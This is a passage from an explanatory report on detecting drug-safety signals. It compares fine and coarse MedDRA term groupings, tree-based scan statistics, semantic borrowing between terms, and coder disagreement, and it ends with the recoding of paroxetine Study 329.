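For each substance and preferred term, the algorithm forecasts the next month's count from the previous six months. It raises a flag if the actual count exceeds the forecast's upper limit and reaches a minimum, which the researchers set at 3 or 5 reports. If at least four of the six months had no reports, a forecast would be unreliable, so any count that reaches the minimum raises a flag.

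The researchers tested the algorithm on 13 past problems. They counted reports by preferred term but defined each problem by broader groupings. One problem, from 2010, involved blood clots in people given a human immunoglobulin product, and a flag on any preferred term in the standardised query for clotting events counted as a detection. Pinheiro and colleagues explain that a contaminant that causes clots may be reported as portal vein thrombosis or as thrombophlebitis, so requiring a rise in one particular term would be unreasonable. A flag also had to fall between one year before and six months after the date the agency logged the problem.

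| Type of problem | Problems tested | Problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| Quality defects | 5 | 5 |
| Medication errors | 5 | 1 |
| Abuse or misuse | 3 | 2 |

About one flag in 97 was useful with a minimum of 3 reports (a positive predictive value of 1.03%), compared with one in 78 with a minimum of 5 (1.29%). The higher minimum lost none of the eight detected problems, but it did lose one quality defect when the researchers excluded reports from published articles.

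The design may overstate detection because, with dozens of terms and an 18-month window, some detections could be coincidences. It may also understate precision, because the researchers counted every flag unrelated to the listed problem as false, even if it pointed to another real problem with the same drug.

The results for quality defects are the most encouraging for catching unforeseen failures. Pinheiro and colleagues left out terms that describe faulty products, so the algorithm had to find the defects from the injuries alone. One of the five defects was the contamination of heparin, a blood thinner, in 2008. Reports of allergic reactions increased, but at first people did not connect them with a defect in the product. Coders could record the reactions with existing terms, so a count of those terms could rise before anyone knew the cause.

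Medication errors had the opposite result. The researchers included the terms that name the error itself, but the algorithm still found only one of five. They could not explain this, but suggested that regulators had only recently begun to collect such reports formally, or that many reports go to other organisations, such as poison control centres.

The researchers also considered grouping terms more broadly for the counts, because they were concerned that a defect causing severe allergic reactions could raise the counts for several terms, such as angioedema and bradycardia, without pushing any of them over the threshold. Their supplementary analysis suggested that pooling the counts might improve positive predictive value, but it pooled all reactions to a substance into one count, which is coarser than any level of MedDRA. A rise in that count may coincide with a known problem, but it doesn't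 show what kind of harm is increasing. Pinheiro and colleagues also warn that higher levels can combine opposites. For example, the group "Product use issues" includes both overdose and underdose, which would indicate different defects.

Dividing the counts by brand name lowered the positive predictive value. It also made two of the five quality defects impossible to analyse, because too few reports named the brand. A bad batch affects one manufacturer's product, so brand ought to be a useful distinction, but only if reporters supply it.

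### "Divide and hide"

Officials who review new drugs at the FDA have argued strongly for combining terms. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Looks To Standardize Premarketing Safety Assessments* quotes Ellis Unger, then director of one of the FDA's drug evaluation offices, as saying that "when you divide the term, signals go away". He said people sometimes call dividing events into small categories "divide and hide". He did not think companies were mainly doing this on purpose. They submit long tables of separate preferred terms because combining them isn't their job.

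In one example, the threshold for including an event in a drug's label is 2% of patients in a trial. Suppose that 500 patients take the drug, and 7 have suicidal thoughts, 2 attempt suicide and 2 have suicidal depression. The separate rates are 1.4%, 0.4% and 0.4%, all below the threshold. If these are 11 different patients, the combined rate is 2.2%, which is above it.

The FDA responded by developing its own groupings, called custom medical queries. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) describes 104 of them. The FDA first used software to find the most common reactions in more than 38,000 drug labels from 1960 to 2017, then asked its review divisions what else they needed. Groups of six to eight reviewers chose the terms for each query, drawing on events recorded in more than 5,000 clinical trials.

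Most queries have a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version contains terms that very likely indicate the condition, such as "Major depression" for depression. The broad version adds terms that only suggest it, such as "Crying" or "Apathy". Four queries also have an algorithmic version, which can combine reported events with laboratory results and timing.

Proestel and colleagues did not think that MedDRA's own levels could group related terms well enough. To count abdominal pain, a reviewer would need to combine at least two high level terms, one of which also contains the unrelated terms "Hiccups" and "Breath odour", which could obscure a signal. MedDRA also places the similar terms "Lethargy", "Listless" and "Fatigue" in three different organ classes.

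The FDA also departed from the standardised queries because they may leave out events presumed not to be drug reactions. The standardised query for acute pancreatitis, for example, excludes alcoholic and viral pancreatitis, while the FDA's query includes them. The FDA did not want to assume in advance which forms of pancreatitis a drug could cause, since a new drug might work through a new mechanism. A trial investigator might also blame alcohol for a case that the drug caused. This precaution is sensible for novel failures, because a category that excludes supposedly irrelevant causes can also exclude an unexpected one.

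The evidence that the custom queries detect more problems is still weak. The FDA tested them on 459 late-stage trials. For each query, it compared patients taking drugs already labelled for the reaction with patients in the control groups. A query passed if the event was more common among those taking the drug. The pass rates were 93% for the narrow queries, 94% for the broad ones and 75% for the algorithmic ones. But the difference did not have to be statistically significant, so a useless query would pass about half the time. More importantly, the test did not compare the queries with individual preferred terms. Proestel and colleagues list that comparison as possible future work.

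Clinical trials also differ from databases of spontaneous reports in ways that favour grouping terms. A trial may have only a few hundred patients, so splitting an event across several terms leaves very few cases under each. The control group directly measures the event's background rate. A reviewer examining one product rather than thousands can look into more false alarms.

A reviewer also has to estimate how often a reaction occurs. If some investigators write "insomnia" and others write "trouble falling asleep", a table that counts these terms separately underestimates the rate of insomnia, even if the signal is obvious in both rows. Spontaneous reports can't provide such a rate either way. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* argues that the detail of preferred terms is useful for coding and analysis but can also obscure a label's message to doctors.

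The American and European positions are therefore closer than the phrase "divide and hide" suggests. Both regulators reject MedDRA's middle levels as the standard unit for detection, and both combine terms that describe nearly the same thing. FDA reviewers also still look at individual terms. The custom queries don't cover every preferred term, and when a query shows a difference between treated and untreated patients, reviewers are expected to check whether a few terms account for it.

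### Choosing terms by how specific they are

The studies so far compared levels that a dictionary's designers had already defined. Terms at the same level can differ greatly in breadth, however. In MeSH, the vocabulary that librarians use to index medical articles, "Tennis Elbow" and "Bone Diseases" are both at the second level. Winnenburg and Shah (2016), in *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*, tried choosing terms by their information content instead:

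information content = −log₂(share of articles indexed under the term or any narrower term)

Rarer terms have a higher information content. A term that applies to one article in 128 scores 7, and one that applies to one in 1,024 scores 10. Winnenburg and Shah chose a range of scores and merged any term that was too specific into a broader term within the range. For example, with a range of 4 to 7.5, they merged "Aneurysm" (7.79) into "Vascular Diseases" (4.03).

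They applied this to 105,354 pairs of drugs and adverse events from the medical literature, and tested the results against a reference set of known reactions and drugs believed not to cause them. They used the proportional reporting ratio and an enrichment test borrowed from genetics, which corrects for events that often occur together. The table gives the best F1 score at each level. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and its maximum is 1.

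| Event terms | Number of terms | Best F1, enrichment test | Best F1, proportional reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information content 7 to 10 (fine) | 607 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Information content 4.5 to 7 | 156 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Information content 1 to 5.5 (coarse) | 99 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Second level of MeSH | 297 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The enrichment test worked best with fine terms and the simple ratio worked worst with them, so an organisation that copies another's level of detail but uses a different statistic could end up with the wrong level. Information content also did less well in the table than theory suggests it should. The ordinary second level of MeSH came within 0.02 of the best result for the enrichment test and was the best choice for the ratio.

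The ratio's results also show dilution in real data. At a threshold of 1, the ratio's sensitivity was 70% with both the finest and the coarsest terms. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity fell to 30% with the finest terms and 4% with the coarsest.

The best level depended on the reaction as well. For drug-induced liver injury and gastrointestinal bleeding, the enrichment test performed better with the fine terms than with the middle range. For kidney injury and heart attacks, it did better with the middle range, where they were counted as "Kidney Diseases" and "Myocardial Ischemia". At the coarsest level, liver injury and gastrointestinal bleeding both became "Digestive System Diseases", so a flag no longer showed which of the two was involved.

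With fine terms, the analysis also ignored about 20% of the original event terms because they had no suitable place in the range from 7 to 10. As a result, 19 of the 1,609 drugs lost all their associated events. Some of the ignored terms were too general. An analysis that accepts only specific terms may have to discard a report or article that describes harm only vaguely.

### Were any of these problems unforeseen?

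These studies support using preferred terms by default for routine searches of large databases, and grouping a few closely related terms when reporters use several names for one condition. They give much less support for using whole levels of a hierarchy. However, these findings depend on which problems the researchers were trying to find, and most were familiar events associated with a new product.

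In Pearson's study, the reactions were new to the drug's label, but the reference database already listed them as events. Regulators already knew about the historical signals in Hill's study. The FDA chose most of its queries because the reactions were common in existing labels. Winnenburg and Shah tested only four outcomes, including heart attacks and acute kidney injury, which drug-safety specialists already monitored actively. Their data also came from published articles, often written by people who already knew about the suspected reaction.

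The quality defects in EudraVigilance come closest to unforeseen failures. People did not expect contaminated heparin, and the algorithm used no terms for contamination. But the injuries were allergic reactions, for which MedDRA already had many terms and a standardised query. The researchers also knew which groupings to check because they were testing the algorithm after the event.

These tests use a reference set that pairs each product with a named event, which researchers must match to terms in the database. If an event has no suitable term, or is scattered over terms that no one has thought to combine, it can't be included until someone has recognised and described it. The problems that are hardest to see under a taxonomy are therefore the least likely to be in the reference set. A study can find that preferred terms detect most of the listed reactions without showing how many others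 went unnoticed because of how the terms divided them.

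## Can a system search several levels at once?

Searching every level of MedDRA requires only a slightly stricter statistical threshold than searching its preferred terms alone. Each extra category is another test, but the preferred terms far outnumber the 2,101 categories above them in version 25.1. For an analyst who already tests every preferred term for a drug, adding all the broader categories raises the Bonferroni threshold from about 4.62 standard deviations to 4.63.

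The Bonferroni correction also does not account for overlap between categories. Ten extra reports of mitral valve disorders are also ten extra reports of heart disorders, so tests on the two categories partly repeat each other. The tree-based scan statistic, often called TreeScan after its software, uses simulation to account for this overlap. The statistician Martin Kulldorff proposed it in 2003 for monitoring deaths from occupational disease, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

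### The calculation, step by step

The analyst starts with a tree of categories. The narrowest categories are its leaves, and broader ones are branches that hold several leaves. A cut consists of one category and everything beneath it, so a tree has as many cuts as categories.

For each cut, let *c* be the number of reports for the drug and *n* the number for all drugs. *C* and *N* are the same two totals for the whole tree. The expected count, calculated from the whole database, is *E* = *C* × *n* / *N*. The analyst then calculates a log likelihood ratio:

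LLR = *c* ln(*c* / *E*) + (*C* − *c*) ln[(*C* − *c*) / (*C* − *E*)]

The LLR measures how much better the data fit a higher rate inside the cut than a single rate everywhere. It is set to 0 if the observed count does not exceed the expected count. *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data* (Park and Jung, 2022) uses *n* and *N* instead of *E* in the formula, but gets the same result.

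Suppose a drug has 100 reports in a database of 10,000, spread over a tree with six leaves. The figures are invented.

| Cut | Observed | Expected | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart disorders** | 28 | 20 | 1.84 |
| **Valve disorders** | 12 | 4 | 5.53 |
| Mitral valve disorder | 7 | 2 | 3.90 |
| Aortic valve disorder | 5 | 2 | 1.63 |
| **Rhythm disorders** | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Fast heartbeat | 9 | 8 | 0.07 |
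| Slow heartbeat | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| **Skin disorders** | 72 | 80 | 0 |
| Rash | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| Itching | 27 | 30 | 0 |

For valve disorders, the sum is 12 ln(12/4) + 88 ln(88/96) = 13.18 − 7.66, or about 5.53. This is the largest value in the tree, so it becomes the test statistic. The signal is clearest at this middle level because the leaves split the excess and the heart category dilutes it.

To find out how often chance would produce a maximum LLR of 5.53 or more, a computer assigns the drug's 100 reports to leaves at random, in proportion to each leaf's share of the database. It then calculates all ten LLRs and keeps the largest. After 9,999 repetitions, the p-value is the real maximum's rank among all 10,000, ranked from the largest, divided by 10,000. Here, about 4 random datasets in 1,000 would have a maximum of 5.53 or more, so p is about 0.004.

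Each artificial dataset contributes its largest value from anywhere in the tree, so this one p-value already covers all ten overlapping tests. A Bonferroni correction would have given about 0.007. The simulation is less strict because it uses the values these cuts can produce instead of assuming the worst case.

The analyst can compare the other cuts with the same simulated maximums. Mitral valve disorder has a p-value just under 0.03, so it is also significant, but heart disorders as a whole are not. The analyst therefore gets two flags for what is probably one problem.

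The number of simulations limits how small a p-value can be. *Tree Based Scan Statistics*, a guide to the alternative program TreeMineR, includes sample output in which two disease chapters have log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) of 18.5 and 18.3 but the same p-value of 0.0001. That is the lowest p-value that 9,999 simulations allow, so the LLR is more useful for ranking strong signals.

The p-value accounts for testing many categories for one drug, but not for testing many drugs. An organisation that scans 1,000 harmless drugs at a 5% threshold should still expect false alarms for about 50 of them.

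### Two studies of the same four drugs

In *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic*, Kulldorff and colleagues used the method to look for harm from selected antifungal and diabetes drugs in the electronic health records of about three million members of US health plans. Of 732 disease groupings, 24 were statistically significant. Many of these overlapped, leaving 10 separate disease categories. Five were known effects of the drugs, four were probably due to confounding, and one seemed worth investigating.

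The four confounded signals reflected real associations, so a stricter correction for multiple tests would not necessarily have removed them. People who take a diabetes drug have diabetes, which damages eyes, kidneys and blood vessels. The scan can correctly detect that such damage is more common among the drug's users without showing that the drug caused it.

Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, analysed the same data with the Gamma Poisson Shrinker, one of the methods in Pearson's study. They applied it separately at each of the tree's four levels and compared its flags with the tree scan's. The rows below, from their tables for the diabetes drug pioglitazone, show why searching several levels can help. The p-values come from the tree scan.

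| Category | Observed | Expected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coronary atherosclerosis and other heart disease** | 51 | 18.2 | 0.00001 |
| Angina | 16 | 6.3 | 0.08 |
| Other chronic heart disease | 15 | 5.2 | 0.03 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 11 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| Unstable angina | 5 | 2.0 | Above 0.90 |
| Other acute ischaemic heart disease | 4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Every narrow category had at least twice as many cases as expected, but only one was significant at the 5% level, and not by much. The group containing them was highly significant. The antifungal drug terbinafine shows the opposite pattern. The liver problems reported with it were concentrated in one narrow category, with 14 cases against 2.8 expected (p = 0.00002). The evidence was weaker for digestive diseases as a whole, with 63 cases against 37.2 expected (p = 0.007).

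Overall, the tree scan raised 71 flags, including all 48 that the shrinker raised. This doesn't show that the tree scan is better, because Brown and colleagues counted nested categories separately, had no reference set, and judged that all of the shrinker's flags were known reactions or could reasonably be due to confounding. Their count of 71 also differs from the 24 significant groupings in the companion study, which used the same data, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than either total.

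The shrinker missed five of the tree scan's strongest signals, all with large counts and low ratios. One was for musculoskeletal diseases among pioglitazone users, with 187 cases against 131.8 expected. That excess is nearly five standard deviations, but the ratio is only 1.4, and the shrinker's rule required the lower end of the ratio's interval to reach 1.5. The tree scan has no such minimum, which explains much of the difference between the methods.

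### Does the search cost sensitivity?

Simulations can test a method against signals that researchers have planted. For *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* (2020), Park, Jung and colleagues created artificial databases with 500 drugs and 300 kinds of event, arranged in two levels taken from WHO-ART. They ran the tree scan on both levels together. They ran each of the other methods on one level at a time, then merged the results.

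The table shows four of the methods at their usual thresholds, for databases of 300,000 reports. The first column of figures comes from databases with no real signals. The other two come from databases in which 3% of the events were real signals, reported between 1.2 and 10 times as often as the rest.

| Method | Chance of at least one false signal | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
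| Proportional reporting ratio | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Gamma Poisson Shrinker | 0.0% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Likelihood ratio test, one level at a time | 6.8% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Tree scan | 5.2% | 0.44 | 0.99 |

Only the tree scan kept its false-alarm rate at the intended 5% throughout. The proportional reporting ratio found more real signals than the tree scan, but half of its flags were wrong. When the planted signals were weaker, at 1.2 to 4 times the normal rate, the tree scan's sensitivity fell to 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the proportional reporting ratio. Park and colleagues concluded that no method was best on every measure and recommended using several.

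The simulation was a poor test of the tree scan's main advantage, because the researchers chose the affected events at random instead of placing them together on a branch, so the hierarchy contained no useful information. The fairest comparison is with the likelihood ratio test, which uses essentially the same statistic without searching the levels jointly. The tree scan had slightly better sensitivity and matched it on positive predictive value, so the wider search apparently did not reduce either measure, even without a useful hierarchy.

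The method assumes that an empty category is empty by chance. But some combinations are impossible, such as a pregnancy complication with a drug that only men take, and others occur but never reach the database. Park and Jung note that between 50% and 99.99% of event categories were empty for individual drugs in US reports from 2006 to 2011. They developed a version of the method that estimates how many empty categories are not due to chance. In their simulations, it outperformed the ordinary scan when there were many such categories.

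### Current use

Li and colleagues found 44 studies of the tree scan published by May 2025, of which 31 applied the method and 13 developed or tested it. Vaccine safety was the most common application, with 16 studies, followed by drug safety with 10. Most studies used health records or insurance claims, which show how many people took a product, and relied on the diagnosis codes that doctors and hospitals already use. Only one used MedDRA, the terminology used in most of the studies of coarse and fine terms, so there is little direct evidence on how the tree scan performs with it.

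The largest institutional user of the tree scan is probably the FDA. A 2007 law requires it to maintain a system that identifies potential safety signals, and it does so through Sentinel, a network of health databases. The Sentinel Initiative's *Signal Identification in the Sentinel System* lists completed work to build the tree scan into Sentinel's standard tools and to adjust it for confounding, and a continuing project on pregnancy.

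Routine use has not yet produced a striking discovery. The FDA recently completed three signal identification studies in Sentinel, on semaglutide, erenumab and a version of filgrastim. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, reviewers judged none of the alerts to be a new signal, but the pattern of alerts matched what was already known about each drug. These results are reassuring about false alarms, but they are weaker evidence that the system can detect unforeseen harms, because these three drugs may not have had any left to find.

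### A tree that keeps growing

MedDRA changes twice a year, but virologists rename and subdivide the branches of a virus's family tree much more often. From August 2021 to November 2023, New York City's health department scanned the COVID-19 virus's family tree every week for emerging variants. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

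Their version scans time as well as the tree. For each variant together with its descendants, it tests whether the share of cases has risen over the most recent 14 days, 15 days and so on up to 28, compared with the rest of a 12-week period. The simulations shuffle the dates of the cases, so the p-value accounts for searching all the time windows and branches.

On 22 June 2023, the scan covered about 200 variants in just over four minutes and flagged six. One was EG.5.1, with 11 cases where 2.5 were expected. Chance alone would produce a cluster that unusual about once in 35 years of weekly scans. The signal was stronger for EG.5.1 than for the broader lineage two levels above it, so the scan also indicated where on the tree to look. The World Health Organization designated the parent lineage, EG.5, a variant of interest seven weeks later.

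The health department was much slower to find a group of variants called BQ, which had circulated in the city for more than a month before the scan first flagged them on 20 October 2022. The delay occurred because the software that assigns each virus sample to a variant on the tree did not yet recognise all the BQ cases. The signal appeared as soon as an update reassigned them. The scan had needed only 11 cases to flag EG.5.1, because that variant already had a name and a place on the tree.

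The update could reassign old cases only because laboratories had kept the genetic sequences, not just the variant names. The department also allowed cases to be assigned to any level of the tree. If a laboratory could place a sample only within a broad lineage, the case still counted towards that lineage and every branch above it. Such a rule avoids forcing a vague report into a narrow category or discarding it.

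The department used the same method on *Salmonella* infections and found 17 clusters in a year. Two were errors, in which laboratories had sequenced more than one sample from the same patient, and the other 15 were worth investigating. One of the 15 consisted of seven infections grouped at a broader level than the department's usual rules cover. It contained three smaller groups, two of which were already under investigation in several states.

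### Groups that cross the branches

A tree scan can find only groups that the tree already contains. Greene and colleagues warn that outbreaks from reptiles or backyard poultry often involve several types of *Salmonella*, which lie on different branches, so the scan could miss them. The vaccine cases that combined blood clots with low platelet counts had the same problem in MedDRA.

One remedy is to add branches. The TreeScan software lets a category have more than one parent, a feature New York later used for variants that descend from two lineages. An analyst could probably also use it to add a hand-made grouping of preferred terms, but somebody has to think of the grouping beforehand, and the scan then has one more cut to evaluate.

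Researchers have therefore tried to group terms automatically by meaning. Dupuch, Dupuch and colleagues (2014) did this for the 18,209 preferred terms then in MedDRA, in *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*. They linked the terms to SNOMED CT, a more detailed medical vocabulary that records what kind of abnormality a term describes and where in the body it occurs. They could then measure the distance between two terms by counting the links between them.

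Abdominal abscess and pharyngeal abscess, for example, are 4 links apart in the hierarchy of adverse reactions and 10 links apart by body part, but 0 apart by type of abnormality, since both are abscesses. Dupuch and colleagues gave the type of abnormality double weight, so the overall distance is (4 + 10 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 3.5. They also compared the wording of terms, which placed "muscle pain" under "pain" and matched it with "muscle ache". Their clusters could reproduce parts of the standardised queries that experts had built by hand, and they proposed giving the clusters to experts as drafts.

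Newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to terms so that terms with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Knowledge-based Graphical Method for Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trials* (Vandenhende, Georgiou et al., 2025) used embeddings to cluster the events from three trials. In a trial of a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, the software formed a "liver damage" cluster that included both injuries and abnormal laboratory results, which MedDRA's hierarchy separates. All of the cluster's terms were more common with the treatment than with placebo.

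However, doctors already knew that the therapy could affect the liver, and the study did not measure performance systematically. Its authors work for ClinBAY, which makes the software. The method left 28 of the trial's 72 terms outside any cluster. An unprecedented reaction may well be among the terms that resemble nothing else, so analysts would still need to read the unclustered terms.

### Borrowing from similar terms

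Grouping treats two terms as either identical or unrelated. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each narrow term its own estimate but moves it towards the estimates for related terms. The fewer reports a term has, the more its estimate moves, so a term with many reports hardly changes.

In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which the amount borrowed depends on similarity of meaning. They gave each pair of preferred terms a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on MedDRA and SNOMED CT, and ignored scores below 0.3. For each drug, the estimate for one term could then draw on the estimates for similar terms. The estimates are base-2 logarithms of the observed-to-expected ratio, so 0 means as many reports as expected and 1 means twice as many.

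In its simplest form, the method first calculates what the neighbours suggest:

neighbours' average = Σ(similarity × log ratio / variance) / Σ(similarity / variance)

A neighbour counts for more if its meaning is similar to the term's and if its estimate is precise. Suppose a term has a log ratio of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5, which includes 0, so the term is not flagged. Two neighbours have log ratios of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their similarity scores are 0.9 and 0.4. Their weighted average is 1.69. Combining this average with the term's own data raises the lower end of the interval to about 0.9, so the term is now flagged, although it has no additional reports.

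Borrowing from neighbours is risky if they are misleading, so the method mixes their average with a cautious starting assumption that the drug has no effect on the term. The neighbours' share of the mixture starts at the highest similarity score, 0.9 in this example, and shrinks if the term's own reports are inconsistent with the neighbours.

The researchers tested the method on 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016, using US reports through 2019. Their reference set contained 2,337 reactions that companies added to the drugs' labels after approval, and a detection counted only if it came before the label change. They compared borrowing by similarity with two alternatives, no borrowing and equal borrowing from all terms in the same high level group term (the second-broadest level of MedDRA). Specificity is the share of negative examples that a method leaves unflagged, and Youden's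 index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 0.501 | 0.75 | 0.250 |
| Borrowing within the MedDRA group | 0.556 | 0.67 | 0.225 |
| Borrowing by similarity | 0.570 | 0.68 | 0.246 |

Borrowing by similarity found 165 reactions that the method without borrowing missed, and missed only 3 that the other method found. It also raised more false alarms, which left Youden's index slightly lower. Based on the published sensitivity and precision, it raised roughly 1,900 extra flags, of which about one in 12 was correct, compared with about one in six of the flags raised without borrowing. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how many flags an organisation can investigate.

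On average, borrowing by similarity detected reactions 1.75 quarters, or about five months, earlier than no borrowing. But of the 1,167 reactions that both methods found, they detected 812 in the same quarter. When only one method found a reaction, the researchers entered the first quarter of 2020 as the other method's detection date, so part of the average reflects that assumption. Borrowing by similarity had the higher Youden's index in the early period, until mid-2018, when a new drug has few reports and data from neighbours add the most.

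Two examples show why similarity worked better than MedDRA's own groups. For one drug, the group containing meningitis also included pneumonia and the common cold, which diluted the signal, whereas the similarity scores gave more weight to bacterial and aseptic meningitis. For another drug, borrowing by similarity detected mouth ulcers five quarters earlier than borrowing within the group and about two and a half years earlier than no borrowing, partly because it used data on inflammation of the mucous membranes, which MedDRA puts in a different group. Haguinet and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the benefits, so they are not typical.

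There are also reasons to wait for a replication. All five authors work for the drug company GSK and hold shares in it, and GSK paid for the study. They chose the method's settings using the same data they tested it on. The choice of settings matters because a more cautious starting assumption raised Youden's index to 0.259, above the figure for no borrowing. The negative examples excluded any term that shared a high level term with a listed reaction. Borrowing seems most likely to cause false alarms among those closely related terms, so the test may have missed some of them.

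The similarity scores are also a weak point. In the researchers' earlier work, their chosen measure was among the best at reproducing expert groupings of terms, yet its F1 score was only 0.403. Terms with similar meanings don't necessarily share a cause, and two effects of the same unfamiliar mechanism may appear unrelated in a medical dictionary. Borrowing from similar terms can strengthen a faint signal when those terms are also rising, but it helps little when a new problem affects one isolated term or several that seem unrelated.

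### The need for a comparison

Tree scans and borrowing both start from an expected count, which requires a comparison. In spontaneous report databases, the comparison is with other drugs. Brown and colleagues instead used periods when health plan members were not taking the drug being studied. Even after adjusting for age, sex and health plan, they found that the drugs' users had about 1.5 times as many events as expected across all categories. Sicker people take more medicines, so the excess probably reflects differences in the patients more than effects of the drugs.

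Another solution is to compare the same people at different times. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety*, a study of elderly cancer patients, counted diagnoses in a risk period and a control period for the same vaccinated people. Traits that stay constant, such as sex or a long-standing illness, then cancel out. Most of the vaccine studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used this design. It suits a single injection followed by a short reaction, but would be harder to apply to a product that people use every day.

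When a system compares the present with the recent past, a large known problem can hide a small new one. When the variant XBB.1.5 spread through New York, it dominated the weekly results. The health department had to restart the comparison period after the variant's share had stabilised so that newer variants could stand out.

A scan that uses only the distribution of reports among categories also can't detect a harm that increases reports in every category by the same proportion. In the invented example, a drug with 1,000 reports, divided among categories in the same proportions as the other drugs' reports, would have an LLR of 0 for every cut, even if it had only 100 reports a year earlier.

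## How finely can reports be coded consistently?

Every method of counting reports depends on the codes people assign, and two people may code the same report differently. Fine categories help only if coders usually pick the same category for the same event. Otherwise, they spread reports of the same failure across several similar categories.

Suppose five preferred terms have similar meanings, and each averages 4 background reports a month. A new failure adds 12 reports a month that all belong under the same one of these terms. Coders give some of the 12 the right term and spread the rest evenly over the other four. They miscode background reports in the same way, so each term's background stays at 4. As in the earlier example, an analyst who tests 500 narrow terms needs 14 reports under one term to raise a flag. With the same allowance for false alarms, an analyst who tests 100 groups of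 five terms needs 37 reports in a group.

| New reports given the right term | Extra reports under that term | Chance of flagging the term | Chance of flagging the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 73% | 21% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 49% | 21% |
| 60% | 7.2 | 24% | 21% |
| 40% | 4.8 | 6% | 21% |

Choosing the wrong term within the group doesn't change the group's total, so the last column stays the same. The narrow term works much better when coding is perfect, but the group works better once coders pick the right term less than about 60% of the time.

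### How often MedDRA coders disagree

*Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) found only one study that had measured disagreement between coders. In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from an HIV trial and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. They differed on only about 5% at higher levels of the hierarchy, because many of the mismatched terms were related.

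Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025) tested harder material in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*. They gave 11 descriptions from real reports to 26 of the 33 people who code drug reports in Norway's public sector. The researchers had agreed on a standard answer for each description, with help from a MedDRA trainer. Only 36% of the coders' answers matched the standard exactly.

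That figure overstates the problem in everyday work, because the researchers chose most of the descriptions for their ambiguity, and coders had to find every term in the standard answer, which sometimes contained four or five. By contrast, Garmann and colleagues describe an FDA comparison of more than 3,000 codes in which patient groups and regulators differed on less than 3%.

Coders were also poor judges of which reports were difficult. The description they rated easiest came from a patient with "water in the body" and swelling of the cheeks, eyes and hands, but no more than three of the 26 coders agreed on any one answer. An organisation that double-checks only the reports its coders find difficult would miss cases like this.

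When coders replaced a standard term with another, the replacement was usually close in meaning. Of 152 replacements, 66% shared a high level term with the standard answer, another 24% shared only an organ class, and the remaining 11% were in a different organ class. Counting by high level term would therefore remove about two thirds of these mismatches. But high level terms are broad, so counting this way could lose more through dilution than it gains in consistency.

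A coarser level can't recover information that coders leave out. One description concerned a brain haemorrhage in a patient admitted after a fall or a faint, with a possible head injury. Of the 26 coders, 23 omitted at least one of the four standard terms without replacing it.

In interviews, some coders said they would code the possible head injury if the suspected medicine acted on the brain, but not if it was an anticoagulant. This makes sense for understanding a single case, but it is risky for finding unforeseen reactions, because coders will tend to record the details that fit what they already know about a drug.

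Coders who disagree with a standard aren't always wrong. None of the coders chose the standard term for a report of "low metabolism", and 20 chose "Hypothyroidism". They explained that Norwegians use the phrase to mean an underactive thyroid. For detecting a signal, 20 coders who agree on a debatable term are more useful than 26 who each choose a different defensible one.

### A practical test for synonyms

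The European Medicines Agency offers a test for which preferred terms an analyst can safely combine. It treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a suspected reaction in a single patient, without a specialist's evaluation, could not necessarily decide between them.

"Periorbital swelling" and "Periorbital oedema" would probably pass this test, since both describe puffiness around the eyes. "Platelet count decreased" and "Thrombocytopenia" might also pass. MedDRA puts them in different organ classes, and the Norwegian coders sometimes used one in place of the other. Nausea and a bleeding ulcer would fail, although both are gastrointestinal events.

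The test suits novel failures because it depends on what a reporter can observe rather than on an assumed cause. It also produces small groups, which the drug-safety studies favoured over whole levels of the hierarchy. However, someone has to judge what a reporter could distinguish, and a record of the terms that coders actually confuse would help check that judgement.

### Suicidal behaviour coded as "emotional lability"

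Consistent coding can also hide a serious problem. In Study 329, the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested the antidepressant paroxetine against an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and described paroxetine as generally well tolerated. The company had coded adverse events with its own dictionary, and most of the suicidal events appeared as "emotional lability", a term for sudden mood swings.

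Le Noury (2015) led a reanalysis of the trial in the *BMJ*. The researchers recoded the trial doctors' original words with MedDRA, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. MedDRA had specific terms for suicidal thoughts and attempts. The table gives the number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in each account of the trial.

| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
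|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

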